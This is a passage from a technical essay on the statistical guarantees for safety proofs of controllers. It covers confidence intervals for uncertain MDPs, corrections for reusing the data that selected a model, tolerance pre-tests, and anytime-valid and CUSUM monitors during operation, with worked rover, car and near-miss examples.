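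Most current tools apply this to Markov decision processes, models in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, describe the standard method:

1. Run the real system and count how often each action in each state leads to each next state.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each transition.
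3. Find the controller's worst result when an adversary may choose any probabilities within the intervals.

To make all the intervals correct together with probability at least 1 − δ, the engineers divide δ by the number of transitions. This Bonferroni correction is conservative here because wider intervals admit more models, and the engineers have to prove the system safe in all of them. The correction divides δ among the parts of one model rather than among rival models.

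The intervals widen slowly as δ is divided among more transitions. One of Schnitzer and colleagues' smaller Mars rover models has about a million transitions. Dividing a δ of 0.001 among them makes the interval for a transition that has never occurred about three times as wide as it would be for a single transition. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) treats the state as several separate components, which reduces the number of intervals and gives each interval a larger share of δ.

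This method also offers some protection when conditions in service differ from those in the test. If the data contain no attempts at an action in some state, the probability intervals for its results run from 0 to 1, and the proof has to allow for the worst result. The robot in Delgrange's warehouse would have to treat an untried shortcut as possibly fatal. This works only if the model represents the shortcut and the corridor as different states, because otherwise safe trips along the corridor count as evidence about the shortcut.

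Engineers often collect more data when the intervals are too wide, then recalculate them. An interval that is reliable at a sample size fixed in advance can be unreliable when the engineers stop because it looks good. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) found that six of seven earlier works used the full error budget at every repetition, which invalidates their proofs. Kueffner and colleagues replace the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, are all correct.

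### Caution and computing time

Verifying against every survivor can make a good controller look useless. In one Mars rover example, Schnitzer and colleagues used 100,000 simulated runs to assess the best controller. The standard intervals showed only that its probability of success was between 0 and 0.797. They allowed each transition to have its own worst case, although the success of every message to the rover depended on the same few unknown quantities, such as the reliability of two satellite channels. Accounting for this shared structure narrowed the range to between 0.488 and 0.515 with the same data.

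In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) saw similar caution in a simulated game where too large a reward caused an explosion. Their safeguard blocked an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gave it too high a probability of harm. With a low plausibility threshold, the set of theories was large and the safeguard blocked almost every action. With a high threshold, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. An owner whose vehicle can hardly ever leave the depot will want a smaller set, but a smaller set is more likely to exclude the true theory.

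Smaller sets with a complicated shape take longer to check. Finding the best controller against an exact set with shared unknowns is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in every case. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enclose the exact set in simpler, larger ones, which keeps the guarantee valid. With the tightest of these, the computation did not finish within two hours on any of the three rover models. A slightly looser one produced the range from 0.488 to 0.515 in about two minutes, and took about 38 minutes on a model with 1.7 million states.

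The requirement can also make verification harder. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers requirements about whole sequences of events, such as returning to the depot after every alarm. If a transition's probability interval runs from zero to some positive number, the data don't settle whether the transition can happen at all. Verification then becomes a game against an adversary who can add or remove the transition, and needs more specialised methods.

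### When the truth is outside the set

The α + ε bound holds only if the true world is among the candidates. Fulton and Platzer's theorem has the same condition, and Bengio and colleagues' bound requires the true theory to have nonzero prior weight. If the true world is missing, a controller that is safe in every surviving model may still be unsafe in reality.

The data sometimes show that the assumed structure is probably wrong. In Schnitzer and colleagues' method, there may be no values of the shared unknowns that fit all the intervals. If the structure is right, the probability of this is at most δ, so when it happens, it is evidence that the structure is wrong. They then go back to the original intervals. But their method pools data from transitions assumed to have the same probability, so if that assumption is wrong, these intervals may be wrong too. Calculating intervals separately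 for each transition would avoid this problem, but the intervals would be wider. A wrong structure can also fit the data, and this check would then not detect it.

Engineers can make the set of models larger to be safer, but they can't include every possible model. Kueffner and colleagues point out that finite data can never rule out a transition with an arbitrarily small probability. Over unlimited time, even a very rare transition can determine whether the system eventually fails. To guarantee anything about eventual failure, engineers must know in advance which transitions are possible, or at least the smallest probability a possible transition can have.

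AI can supply more candidate models, but they may all have the same gap, like simulators built from the same road data. In an experiment by Djaffal and colleagues, agreement with the reference varied more between games than between LLMs, and in the hardest game it averaged less than 0.1 across all five LLMs. Djaffal and colleagues suspect that such games have several reasonable models, but shared mistakes would produce the same pattern.

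## Statistical corrections for reusing the data that selected the model

So far the engineers have used their test missions mainly to pass or reject a model. In practice a team often has only one set of records and uses it to fit the model, test it, revise it until it passes, and then estimate the failure probability.

Suppose 1,000 missions include ten events, each with a different cause, such as low sun on a wet road. The engineers add each cause to the model, change the controller to avoid it, and check the new version against the same records. No events remain, so the model passes. A standard calculation for 1,000 missions without an event gives 95 per cent confidence that the event rate is at most 0.003. But if the ten events came from a pool of 10,000 equally rare causes with a total rate of 0.01, removing ten causes only lowers the rate to 0.00999. The engineers would have removed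 whatever events the records held, so the check would always find none and the 0.003 bound would always be too low.

Statisticians have several corrections for reusing the data that selected the model. A correction can make the calculated error rate accurate and still leave the engineers with an incorrect model that passed the test, so it matters whether each correction addresses both problems or only the first.

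### Why simulating the procedure is not enough

No method that simulates the whole procedure, revisions included, in the world that best fits the data can reliably estimate how often the final number is wrong. Leeb and Pötscher (2006) proved this in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* for regressions in which tests decide which predictors to keep.

Suppose engineers want to estimate how much rain lengthens a car's stopping distance, but are unsure whether their model should also include cold, which has a correlation of 0.9 with rain. They keep cold in the model only if its estimated effect is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If cold has no effect, they drop it 95 per cent of the time, and the estimate for rain is then centred on the true effect. If the effect of cold is two standard errors, they still drop it 48 per cent of the time,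 and the estimate for rain then picks up the effect of cold. When this happens, the estimate is off by about four of its own standard errors, and an ordinary 95 per cent interval misses the true effect of rain more than 98 per cent of the time.

The engineers can't tell which case they are in, because the data are often compatible with both. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because it shrinks the standard error and some smaller effect of cold is then two standard errors in size. A simulation fails because its answer depends on the size of the effect, which the data don't determine.

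The companion paper *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007) shows the same for the distribution averaged over all selections. If an estimate of that distribution becomes accurate for each fixed world as the sample grows, it will be substantially wrong in some nearby world with a probability approaching 1. Resampling the data doesn't help, and according to the paper, the problem is likely to arise with most, if not all, ways of selecting a model.

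Valid bounds are still possible, but they have to allow for every world that the data don't rule out. In the running example, the event rate that best fits 1,000 clean missions is zero. A simulation at that rate would give a whole-procedure failure probability of zero, but the worst-case probability is 0.00037.

### Sample splitting

The simplest correction is to divide the records in two, build and revise the model on one part, and use the other only for the final estimate. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) explains why this works. If the two parts are independent, nothing the engineers did with the first changes the distribution of the second, so ordinary error rates apply to the second. In the example with 10,000 causes, 500 fresh missions would contain at least one event more than 99 per cent of the time and expose the failed revision.

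Splitting the data leaves fewer records for both building and testing the model. Halving the number of clean missions from 1,000 to 500 doubles the 95 per cent bound on the event rate from 0.003 to 0.006. Fithian and colleagues add that records linked in time or space may be impossible to split into independent halves. For example, a week of fog may fall partly in each half.

A held-out set also becomes a less reliable test if people act on the results. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether each of 1,000 held-out records is labelled a near miss. The engineers propose 100 warning signs, also random coin tosses, and measure how often each one agrees with the label. They then build a predictor that takes a majority vote among the signs, reversing those that disagreed more often than they agreed. This predictor is right about 60 per cent of the time on the same 1,000 records, but only half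 the time on new ones.

Nissim, Smith and colleagues (2018) describe how much data is needed to prevent this in *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization*. An analyst asks k questions about population averages, each perhaps prompted by earlier answers, and wants every answer to be within w of the true average. If the analyst sees the plain sample averages, a number of records that grows as k/w² is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. Adding carefully chosen noise to the answers reduces this to √k/w², so 100 questions need about ten times as many records as one. Nissim and colleagues prove that essentially no method of this general kind can improve on √k.

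The held-out set stays reliable for much longer if the engineers learn only whether each version of the model passed or failed, and stop at the first pass. The tenth version then depends on the held-out data only through the fact that nine versions failed. The engineers could in principle have written down all ten in advance, so they can use the earlier correction for many candidates, under which the required number of missions grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions. They lose this advantage once they learn which held-out missions went wrong.

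If engineers split the data and count failures in the second part, the count protects against a wrong model that passed the test, because it doesn't rely on the world model. However, confirming a failure rate of at most 0.00001 per mission at 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 missions without a failure. If they instead use the second part to estimate a parameter for the proof, such as the average braking distance, selection doesn't bias the estimate, but the model may still be wrong.

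### Conditioning on the selection

Splitting discards the first part of the data, although selection may have used very little of it. Fithian and colleagues propose data carving, which discards only the information that decided the selection and uses the rest. Their principle is that "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked."

Their main example is a group of scientists who measure many quantities, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and who pursue only measurements beyond 1 in either direction. For these they test whether the true value is zero, and reject if the measurement is beyond 1.96. That cutoff normally gives a 5 per cent error rate. Among the true zeros that they test, however, the rate is

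P(|Y| > 1.96 given |Y| > 1) = 0.05 / 0.317 = 0.16

A selected measurement follows a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its middle removed. To restore the 5 per cent false positive rate, the scientists need a cutoff c with P(|Y| > c) = 0.05 × 0.317, which gives c = 2.41.

A model test truncates the distribution on the other side, because it removes the results that look bad. Suppose engineers measure how much longer a car's stopping distance is than its model predicts. Let D be the true discrepancy and X the measured one, both in standard errors, with X normally distributed around D. The model passes if X is at most 1.645, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent when D is zero. The engineers then use the same X to put an upper limit on D. The ordinary 95 per cent limit is X + 1.645. The conditional limit after observing a value x is the D that solves

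Φ(x − D) / Φ(1.645 − D) = 0.05

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The left side is the probability of a result as low as x, given a pass.

| Measured discrepancy x | Ordinary upper limit on D | Upper limit given a pass |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 22 |

The ordinary limit can't exceed 3.29 after a pass, so if D is larger than that, the limit is wrong every time the model passes. The conditional limit is right in 95 per cent of passes for every D. The correction is small for a model that passes easily, but it grows without bound as the result approaches the cutoff, because a model with a very large discrepancy would, on the rare occasions when it passed, tend to produce a result just below 1.645.

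This correction does guard against wrong models that pass the test, since D can take any value, but only if they are wrong in the way that D measures. Fithian and colleagues state that the error rates hold within an assumed statistical model and are not guaranteed if that model is misspecified. In the running example, every passing record is the same, so conditioning on a pass leaves no information about the event rate, and the only valid bound on it is again 1.

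### Selection rules that are complicated or unknown

To calculate a conditional limit, the engineers need to know the selection rule. García Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, write the rule as a function p(y), the probability of selection when the data are y. The distribution of the data after selection is then the original distribution multiplied by p(y) and divided by the overall probability of selection. They call the problem ill-posed if p(y) is completely unknown, as it is for a team that revised its model whenever a plot looked odd.

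Even when the selection rule is known, analysts can still have to choose what to treat as fixed. García Rasines and Young give an example in which chance decides how many observations a researcher gets before the selection test. A small sample is more likely to lead to a false selection, so the fact of selection seems to make the sample size informative about the unknown quantity. They recommend treating the sample size as fixed, because the researcher judged the result against the sample actually obtained. Likewise, if bad weather cuts a series of braking trials short, the engineers should calculate the chance of a pass for the number of trials they ran.

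Simple selection rules have exact corrections. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) gives one for the lasso, a regression method that selects predictors by setting many coefficients to zero. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (McGough, Witten and Kessler, 2025) covers studies that report individual effects only if an overall test finds some effect. With a single predictor, the overall and individual tests are the same, so if the predictor has no effect, every reported result is a false positive. A Bonferroni correction doesn't fix this, because it accounts for the number of tests but not for the screening. The paper's corrected p-values need only the figures that regression software normally prints, so readers can compute them for a published study. A regulator could correct a manufacturer's claim in the same way if the manufacturer had published a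 selection rule as simple as this one.

Most selection procedures used in practice can't be described by a formula. The method in *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (Liu and Panigrahi, 2025) requires only that a computer can rerun the selection on synthetic data. Their first example fits a flexible curve whose complexity is chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the curve to part of the data and checks it on the rest. They generated 2,000 data sets that had no real relationship between the variables and in which cross-validation made the same choice as in the original data. The estimated coefficients no longer followed the usual normal distribution. They then trained a neural network to learn an invertible transformation from the distorted distribution back to the normal one, so that ordinary tests work again.

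The method suits a team that lets an AI system revise its world model, because the team can rerun that system on thousands of synthetic records. It can't rerun revisions that people decide on in meetings. The guarantee also depends on how accurate the learned transformation is. A few thousand simulated data sets provide little information about errors at the level of one in 100,000, and because the synthetic data come from the selected model, the correction can't account for a hazard that the model omits.

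### Bounds that hold for every possible selection

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid Post-Selection Inference*, widen the confidence intervals until they hold simultaneously for every coefficient in every model the analyst could have selected. The intervals are therefore valid however the analyst chose the model, whether by running a formal algorithm, looking at a plot, or deciding late to drop one of two variables.

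With 20 possible predictors there are about 10.5 million such coefficients, because each predictor appears in 2^19 submodels. The intervals need to widen less than one might expect from that number. An ordinary 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side when the noise level is known. If the predictors are uncorrelated, each predictor's coefficient is the same in every submodel, and 3.02 standard errors are enough. Correlation increases the required number of standard errors, but never beyond 5.60. As the number of predictors p grows, the width grows at a rate between √(log p) and √p.

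The same idea gives an honest bound for the revision that opened this section. Suppose the engineers had listed the 10,000 possible causes and resolved to remove at most ten. There are about 3 × 10^33 ways to do that. Dividing an error rate of 0.05 among all of them gives a bound on the remaining event rate of

[ln(3 × 10^33) + ln(20)] / 1,000 ≈ 0.08

The true rate of 0.00999 is well below the bound. The bound is about 26 times the engineers' calculated 0.003 because it corrects for fitting the model to the events. If they could have removed any number of causes, the bound would exceed 1 and be uninformative.

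Berk and colleagues also describe their intervals as valid in wrong models, but this gives limited reassurance because each interval is for the coefficient that best fits the data within the selected submodel, and the coefficient's meaning can change from one submodel to the next. In their example, younger people might seem less likely to buy a new gadget when the model omits income, but more likely than older people with the same income when the model includes it. Both coefficients are correct, but they measure different things. Similarly, an interval for the effect of speed on braking, in a model that leaves out ice, can be valid for the average of the roads tested and still be wrong for an icy one. A simultaneous bound on an event rate is more useful for safety, because the rate is the quantity that matters, at least under test conditions.

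### Selection with added noise

A selection rule that depends only weakly on the data falls between a fully known rule and a completely arbitrary one. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (Zrnic and Jordan, 2022) measures this dependence by comparing the analyst with an oracle who knows the selection rule and the true distribution but hasn't seen the data. A selection is stable with parameter s if, for almost all data sets, no choice is more than e^s times as likely as it is for the oracle.

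Suppose that for each fixed choice an interval misses the true value with probability at most δe^(−s). The oracle chooses without seeing the data, so the oracle's interval has this error rate too. The analyst's choice can multiply the probability of any combination of data and choice by at most e^s, which gives

P(the analyst's interval misses) ≤ e^s × δe^(−s) = δ

Exceptional data sets add a small extra term, for which the analyst has to set aside part of the error rate.

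Analysts can make a selection rule stable by adding random noise before they choose. Zrnic and Jordan consider an analyst who reports only the largest of many estimated effects. With 100 effects, a Bonferroni interval is ±3.48 standard errors. If the analyst adds noise before choosing, with s equal to 1 and half of the error rate set aside, ±2.60 standard errors is enough. But the noise then averages more than seven standard errors in size, so the choice is close to random unless one effect is much larger than the rest. In their simulations, this method still did better than sample splitting at the same interval width. It also works when the records can't be split into independent halves.

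For a safety proof, the argument limits the inflation factor to e^s, or about 2.7 when s is 1, provided the proof would be right for any model chosen without looking at the data. The extra term for exceptional data sets must be small compared with 0.00001, which requires even more noise. Noise does not help a team whose candidates are all wrong, because even a perfectly stable selection would pick a wrong model.

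Combining several safe procedures can also be unsafe. Nissim and colleagues construct a small collection of procedures that each protect against overfitting almost as well as possible, and prove that somebody who sees all the outputs can find a question on which the sample is completely misleading. Differential privacy, the technique from private data analysis on which Zrnic and Jordan build, doesn't have this flaw, because its guarantees weaken at a known rate as analysts combine procedures. Several teams that share one set of test records would therefore need a common method and a shared limit on how far the guarantee may weaken.

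### Whether the guarantee should be conditional on a pass

Goeman and Solari (2024), in *On selection and conditioning in multiple testing and selective inference*, argue that conditioning on the selection wastes information. They treat the selection and the tests after it as a single method, which starts with every hypothesis the analyst might have tested and ends with those the analyst rejects. If a method's error rate is at most 5 per cent given each possible selection, it is also at most 5 per cent on average across selections. The best method that meets the average requirement must therefore be at least as powerful as any method that meets the requirement for each selection.

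Conditioning on the selection can substantially reduce statistical power. In the simplest example, an analyst keeps only hypotheses with p-values below 0.5, then divides those p-values by 0.5 to correct for the selection. A p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. In a simulation with 100 hypotheses, a conditional test of the most significant one lost power as the number of real effects grew, because it compares the smallest p-value with the second smallest. Analysts can also provably improve on sample splitting when the aim is to avoid even one false rejection. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli had already called conditioning too conservative in 2005, according to *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*.

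Defenders of conditioning reply that people act on the results they are given. As Leeb and Pötscher put the argument, once the selection is known, the relevant data sets are those that would have led to it. García Rasines and Young want error rates to be correct among the results that researchers report.

In the braking example, suppose the true discrepancy D is 3.5 standard errors. The model passes the test 3.2 per cent of the time, and whenever it passes, the ordinary upper limit is too low. Counted over all outcomes, however, the limit is wrong only 3.2 per cent of the time, within the permitted 5 per cent. The unconditional standard counts every rejection as a success, so the ordinary limit meets it without correction, whatever the value of D. That standard may satisfy a regulator who judges the procedure in advance, but not an operator whose model has passed.

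Goeman and Solari do accept selection-adjusted results on their own if the analyst didn't control the selection and uncorrected results would have been acceptable for a selection fixed in advance. The buyer of a system that somebody else tested is roughly in that position. Goeman and Solari's strongest objection remains, though, which is that conditioning on a pass discards the evidence it gives that the discrepancy is small. As a result, a measured discrepancy of 1.5 can lead to a limit of 22. Zrnic and Jordan mention a compromise by Isaiah Andrews and colleagues that produces intervals between the conditional and unconditional ones.

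### Testing whether an error is within a tolerance

Conventional model tests check for any error, although every model has some. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026) instead test whether the error is below a stated tolerance, M, in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, a revision of their paper on difference-in-differences. Their linking assumption is that a departure from parallel trends doesn't grow after the policy starts, and it applies only to departures within M.

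They measure the departure by how much the gap between the two groups changes from one period to the next. Researchers can take the average size of these changes or the largest one, depending on how they think trouble would show itself. The test has no critical value to look up. It passes if the estimated severity before the policy, Ŝ_pre, is at most M. The researchers then report

estimated effect ± (κ × Ŝ_pre + allowance for chance)

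The first term in the brackets covers the largest bias that the assumption permits. With four periods after the policy, the multiplier κ is 2.5 if severity means the largest change and 4 if it means the average change. The second term covers random error in the estimated effect and the estimated severity.

If the true severity is well below M, a pass is nearly certain in a large sample. Conditioning on a pass multiplies an error rate by at most 1/P(pass), which is close to 1 in this case, so the interval stays valid. A conventional test for any departure lacks this property, because small but harmful departures pass some of the time, as in Roth's simulations.

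In simulations with 100 people per group and period, when the true severity was below M, the new intervals reached their stated coverage among data sets that passed, but the conventional intervals did not. When the severity was above M, neither was reliable. Mikhaeil and Harshaw had made the later departure ten times as large in those cases, so the few data sets that passed were badly misleading.

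They also reanalysed a reform in Vietnam that abolished elected district councils. Two outcomes, cultural programmes and tap water, passed the test, and both intervals included zero. They report no estimate for a third, agricultural support centres, because the earlier trends differed too much. In a second illustration, on gun laws in Virginia, assault rates passed with one combination of severity measure and tolerance and failed with another. Engineers who tried both combinations after seeing the data would again be selecting a test by its result.

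To apply the method to a safety proof, suppose a car's stopping distance is on average D metres longer than its world model predicts and the model is otherwise right. The engineers choose a tolerance of 2 metres. Up to that point they are willing to assume that D is no larger in service than in the trials. They then proceed as follows:

1. They run 100 braking trials, which give an estimate of 0.6 metres with a standard error of 0.1.
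2. They check that the estimate is below the threshold for a pass.
3. They add 4.75 standard errors to it, which gives an upper limit of about 1.08 metres. The chance that such a limit is too low is one in a million.
4. They prove that the controller fails with probability at most 0.00001 for every D up to 1.08 metres.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw's test would set the threshold in the second step at the tolerance itself, which is too lenient here. A car with a D of 2.2 metres would pass 2.3 per cent of the time and might then fail on every mission, because the assumption doesn't limit D in service for such a car. If the engineers lower the threshold to 1.57 metres, a car with a D above 2 metres passes at most once in 100,000 times. With a perfect fallback, the whole-procedure failure probability is then at most 0.000011 in every world that satisfies the assumption. This is the sum of 0.00001 from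 the proof and 0.000001 for a limit that is too low, so the inflation factor is 1.1.

It is so low because 100 trials measure this error precisely. A car with a D of 0.6 metres passes almost every time, and one with a dangerous D almost never does. After a pass, the same figure is also valid for any car with a D of 1 metre or less. It is not valid for a car with a D of 3 metres that passed by a very unlikely chance, and the calculation requires the estimate to follow a normal distribution out to tail probabilities of one in a million.

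The method therefore handles both reused data and a wrong surviving model, provided that the trials measure the kind of error the model makes and the error doesn't grow. Trials on dry roads, for example, don't measure a model's error on ice. The method also doesn't help in the running example, where the error to measure is the event rate itself. Whatever tolerance the engineers had chosen, 1,000 clean missions would still be consistent with a rate 300 times the modelled one.

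## Monitors that keep testing the model during operation

Roadworks, worn sensors or new software in other vehicles can make an accurate model wrong after deployment, and a test that ended before then can't detect the change. Many test-and-switch designs therefore keep testing the model during operation. Because this test never ends, the model has "passed" only in the sense that the monitor has raised no alarm so far.

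In the running example, the monitor has to track something more frequent and less harmful than an event, because an event in service is the failure it ought to prevent. Suppose the vehicle records near misses, such as emergency braking, and the model predicts one in every 1,000 missions, a hundred times the rate of events.

Engineers also can't simply repeat an ordinary test. If they test each new batch of 1,000 missions at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a correct model has a 63 per cent chance of being rejected at least once in 100 batches. They can either limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole life of the system, or accept some false alarms and limit their frequency.

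### Anytime-valid tests

An anytime-valid test keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below α, however long it runs. Such tests use an e-process, which behaves like the money of a gambler who bets against the model. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets at odds that would be fair if the model were right. If the model is right, the gambler makes no money on average, whatever the betting strategy or rule for stopping. Formally, an e-process is a sequence of non-negative numbers W_1, W_2, …, each calculated from the data so far, whose expected value under the model is at most 1 at every stopping time. A stopping time is a moment chosen by a rule that uses only the data available by then.

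Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, follows from this definition:

P_M(W_n ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α

This is because the gambler could stop on first reaching 1/α. If the probability of reaching it were above α, the gambler's expected money would exceed α × 1/α = 1, which the definition rules out. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of α = 0.5, where the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most 50%.

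In the near-miss example, the engineers might fear that the true near-miss rate is 0.01, not the model's 0.001. After each mission, they multiply W by the probability of what happened at the feared rate, divided by its probability under the model. A near miss multiplies W by 10, and a mission without one multiplies it by about 0.991. If the model is right, the average multiplier is exactly 1. With α at 0.01, the monitor raises the alarm when W reaches 100. If the near-miss rate is 0.01 from the start, the alarm comes after about 330 missions.

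At any point in service, a correct model has at least a 1 − α chance of having caused no alarm, so the limit of 1/(1 − α) on the inflation factor, derived earlier for a single test, holds throughout service. With α at 0.01, the limit is about 1.01 regardless of the number of missions. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the inequality also holds at any stopping time, so people may check W at any time and act on the result.

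The threshold 1/α is often stricter than it needs to be. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives the example of a test with a permitted error rate of 5 per cent whose probability of ever rejecting a correct model is only 3.2 per cent. Engineers who fix the service life in advance can sometimes calculate a lower threshold and detect model errors sooner. If they later extend the service life, they may lose the guarantee.

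*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) applies this standard to the safety proof itself. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the system's state that falls on average as long as the system behaves as verified. The monitor checks whether the function still falls on average, and keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm, across all sampling times, below a chosen limit. The paper doesn't guarantee how reliably the monitor catches a certificate that no longer holds, which is left to experiments.

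Anytime-valid tests can be very slow to detect a late change. While the model is right, the gambler in the near-miss example loses steadily, and after 10,000 missions W is typically about 10^−29. If the near-miss rate then rises to 0.01, W needs about 5,100 missions to climb back to 100, compared with 330 if the rate had been 0.01 from the start. A better betting strategy would lose less, but Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, point out that no detector with a limited chance of ever raising a false alarm can guarantee a maximum delay that holds no matter when the change occurs.

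### Detectors that eventually raise a false alarm

To react quickly to late changes, a monitor has to discount old successes. The CUSUM method, from 1954, in effect lets a new gambler join with 1 unit at every mission and raises the alarm when the richest one reaches a threshold b. With b at 10,000, it detects the rise in near misses after roughly 650 missions, whenever the rise occurs. But because new gamblers keep joining, one will eventually reach b by luck and trigger the alarm even if the model stays right. Engineers tune the detector by its average run length, the mean time to a false alarm, which here is at least b missions.

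For many detectors of this type, the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) credits this result to Moshe Pollak and Alexander Tartakovsky. If the average run length is b, the chance of no alarm by time t is about e^(−t/b). Conditioning on no alarm can multiply a failure probability by at most one over that chance, so the bound on this inflation grows as e^(t/b).

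| Time in service, in average run lengths | Chance of no false alarm yet | Limit on the factor if survival is exponential | Limit guaranteed by an e-detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 37% | 2.7 | none |
| 3 | 5% | 20 | none |

The average run length alone gives little information about false alarms early in service. Ramdas describes a detector that raises a false alarm at step 1 with probability one half and otherwise at step 7. Its average run length is 4, but the limit on the factor is already 2 after the first step. An e-detector rules out this case. It is like an e-process, except that its permitted expected value grows by 1 with each step, and Ramdas shows that the chance of a false alarm by time t is then at most t/b. This bound gives no guarantee from step b onward, because a detector that always raises an alarm at exactly step b also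 satisfies the condition.

Some engineers want a monitor that is most sensitive at the start, when installation faults show up. In one of Ramdas's examples, a detector with an average run length of 100 has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm on its first observation. It immediately detects a shift of one standard deviation 39 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a detector with constant sensitivity. It detects later changes slightly more slowly, with a worst average delay of 11.5 observations compared with 10.8.

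### Why false alarms can make survivors more dangerous

These factors are upper limits. If alarms and failures are independent under the model, the actual factor is exactly 1, even when only one system in a thousand has gone without an alarm.

A faulty sensor can create the dependence. Suppose that, in the model, one sensor in 100,000 leaves the factory dead. A dead sensor never causes an alarm, and the vehicle fails the first time it meets ice. Averaged over all vehicles, the probability of failing on the first icy mission is 0.00001, which matches the proof. Working sensors cause false alarms at random. After three average run lengths without ice, only 5 per cent of the vehicles with working sensors have had no alarm, compared with all of those with dead sensors. Dead sensors are therefore 20 times as common among vehicles without an alarm as among all vehicles, and the probability of failing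 on the first icy mission is also 20 times as high.

If the owner inspects vehicles after false alarms and returns them to service, the fleet as a whole again meets the level of safety given in the proof. A vehicle that has never raised an alarm is still 20 times as likely as the average vehicle to have a dead sensor, so the owner has good reason to send its sensor a test signal.

False alarms also do harm by putting vehicles into a less safe fallback mode. If nobody returns vehicles to service, about 95 per cent of them are in fallback mode after three average run lengths, even though the model is right. If the fallback fails once in 1,000 missions, the failure probability of the whole procedure is then about 0.00095 per mission, 95 times the proved number. An anytime-valid test with α at 0.01 keeps this probability at about 0.00002.

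### Failures between a change and the alarm

Suppose the event rate rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001 and the monitor takes 200 missions to raise the alarm. The chance of at least one failure in the meantime is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 0.0198

or about 2 per cent, against 0.2 per cent under the old rate. If the delay varies but doesn't depend on whether the system fails, the chance is at most the new event rate multiplied by the average delay.

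How serious this is depends on which probability is used. If such a change happens once in 100,000 missions, the delay adds only about 0.0000002 to the long-run failure rate per mission, which a regulator might ignore. But for a passenger who travels after the change and before the alarm, the failure probability is 0.0001, ten times the proved number.

The delay of a CUSUM detector is roughly the logarithm of its threshold divided by the average growth of log W per observation after the change. Saha and Ramdas simulated a shift of one standard deviation with a threshold of 1,000 and found an average delay of about 13 observations, close to the 14 this formula gives. A shift a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long to detect, or 1,400 observations. At a failure rate of 0.0001 per observation, the chance of failing before the alarm would be about 0.13 per cent for the large shift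 and 13 per cent for the small one. Raising the threshold from 1,000 to a million to make false alarms rarer only doubles the delay, a much smaller increase than the smaller shift causes.

Larger changes are detected sooner but don't necessarily cause less harm before the alarm. In the near-miss example with a threshold of 10,000, if failures and near misses both become ten times as frequent, the delay is about 650 missions and the chance of a failure before the alarm is about 6 per cent. If both become a hundred times as frequent, the delay falls to about 40 missions, but the chance of a failure is still about 4 per cent. The alarm requires at least four near misses, and one failure occurs for every hundred near misses, so even the quickest detection carries a risk of about 4 per cent. Engineers can reduce this risk only by monitoring something that gives many more warnings per failure.

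The calculation also assumes that near misses and failures become more frequent together. If a new hazard causes failures without causing near misses first, like a forklift at a blind corner, the monitor raises alarms no more often than its usual false-alarm rate.

*CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for the continual monitoring and regulation of AI risk, converts a bound on a monitor's average delay into a limit that the delay will probably not exceed. It divides the bound by the permitted chance of exceeding the limit, so an average of 200 missions and a 1 per cent chance give a limit of 20,000 missions. *CENTRY* warns that this limit can be loose. At a constant event rate of 0.0001 per mission, a system is more likely than not to fail within 20,000 missions. Multiplying the same rate by the average delay gives a much more useful figure of 2 per cent.

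### Refitting the model after an alarm

After an alarm, engineers may want to correct the model with the latest data and put the system back into service. But those data triggered the alarm because they looked unusual, which may be partly due to chance.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the average of 25 recent stopping distances differs from the model's prediction by at least three standard errors. Even if nothing has changed, a false alarm will eventually occur, and the average of those 25 distances will be at least three standard errors too long or too short. An ordinary 95 per cent interval calculated from them will miss the true average every time this happens. If the distances are too short, a model refitted to them will underestimate stopping distances, and a controller that relies on it will follow too closely.

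Until recently, statisticians had paid little attention to inference after detection. Saha and Ramdas offer a method that works with any detector that a computer can rerun on simulated data. Their main aim is to construct a confidence set for the time of the change, and that time determines which data describe the new conditions.

They first prove that one natural goal is out of reach. If a detector eventually raises a false alarm in any case, no set of times up to the alarm can contain the true time of change with 95 per cent probability, because the alarm may have come before any change. They therefore ask for 95 per cent coverage among the cases in which the alarm came after the change. To get it, they test each candidate time t and keep it unless the test rejects it at the level

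0.05 × P(no alarm before t, if nothing changes)

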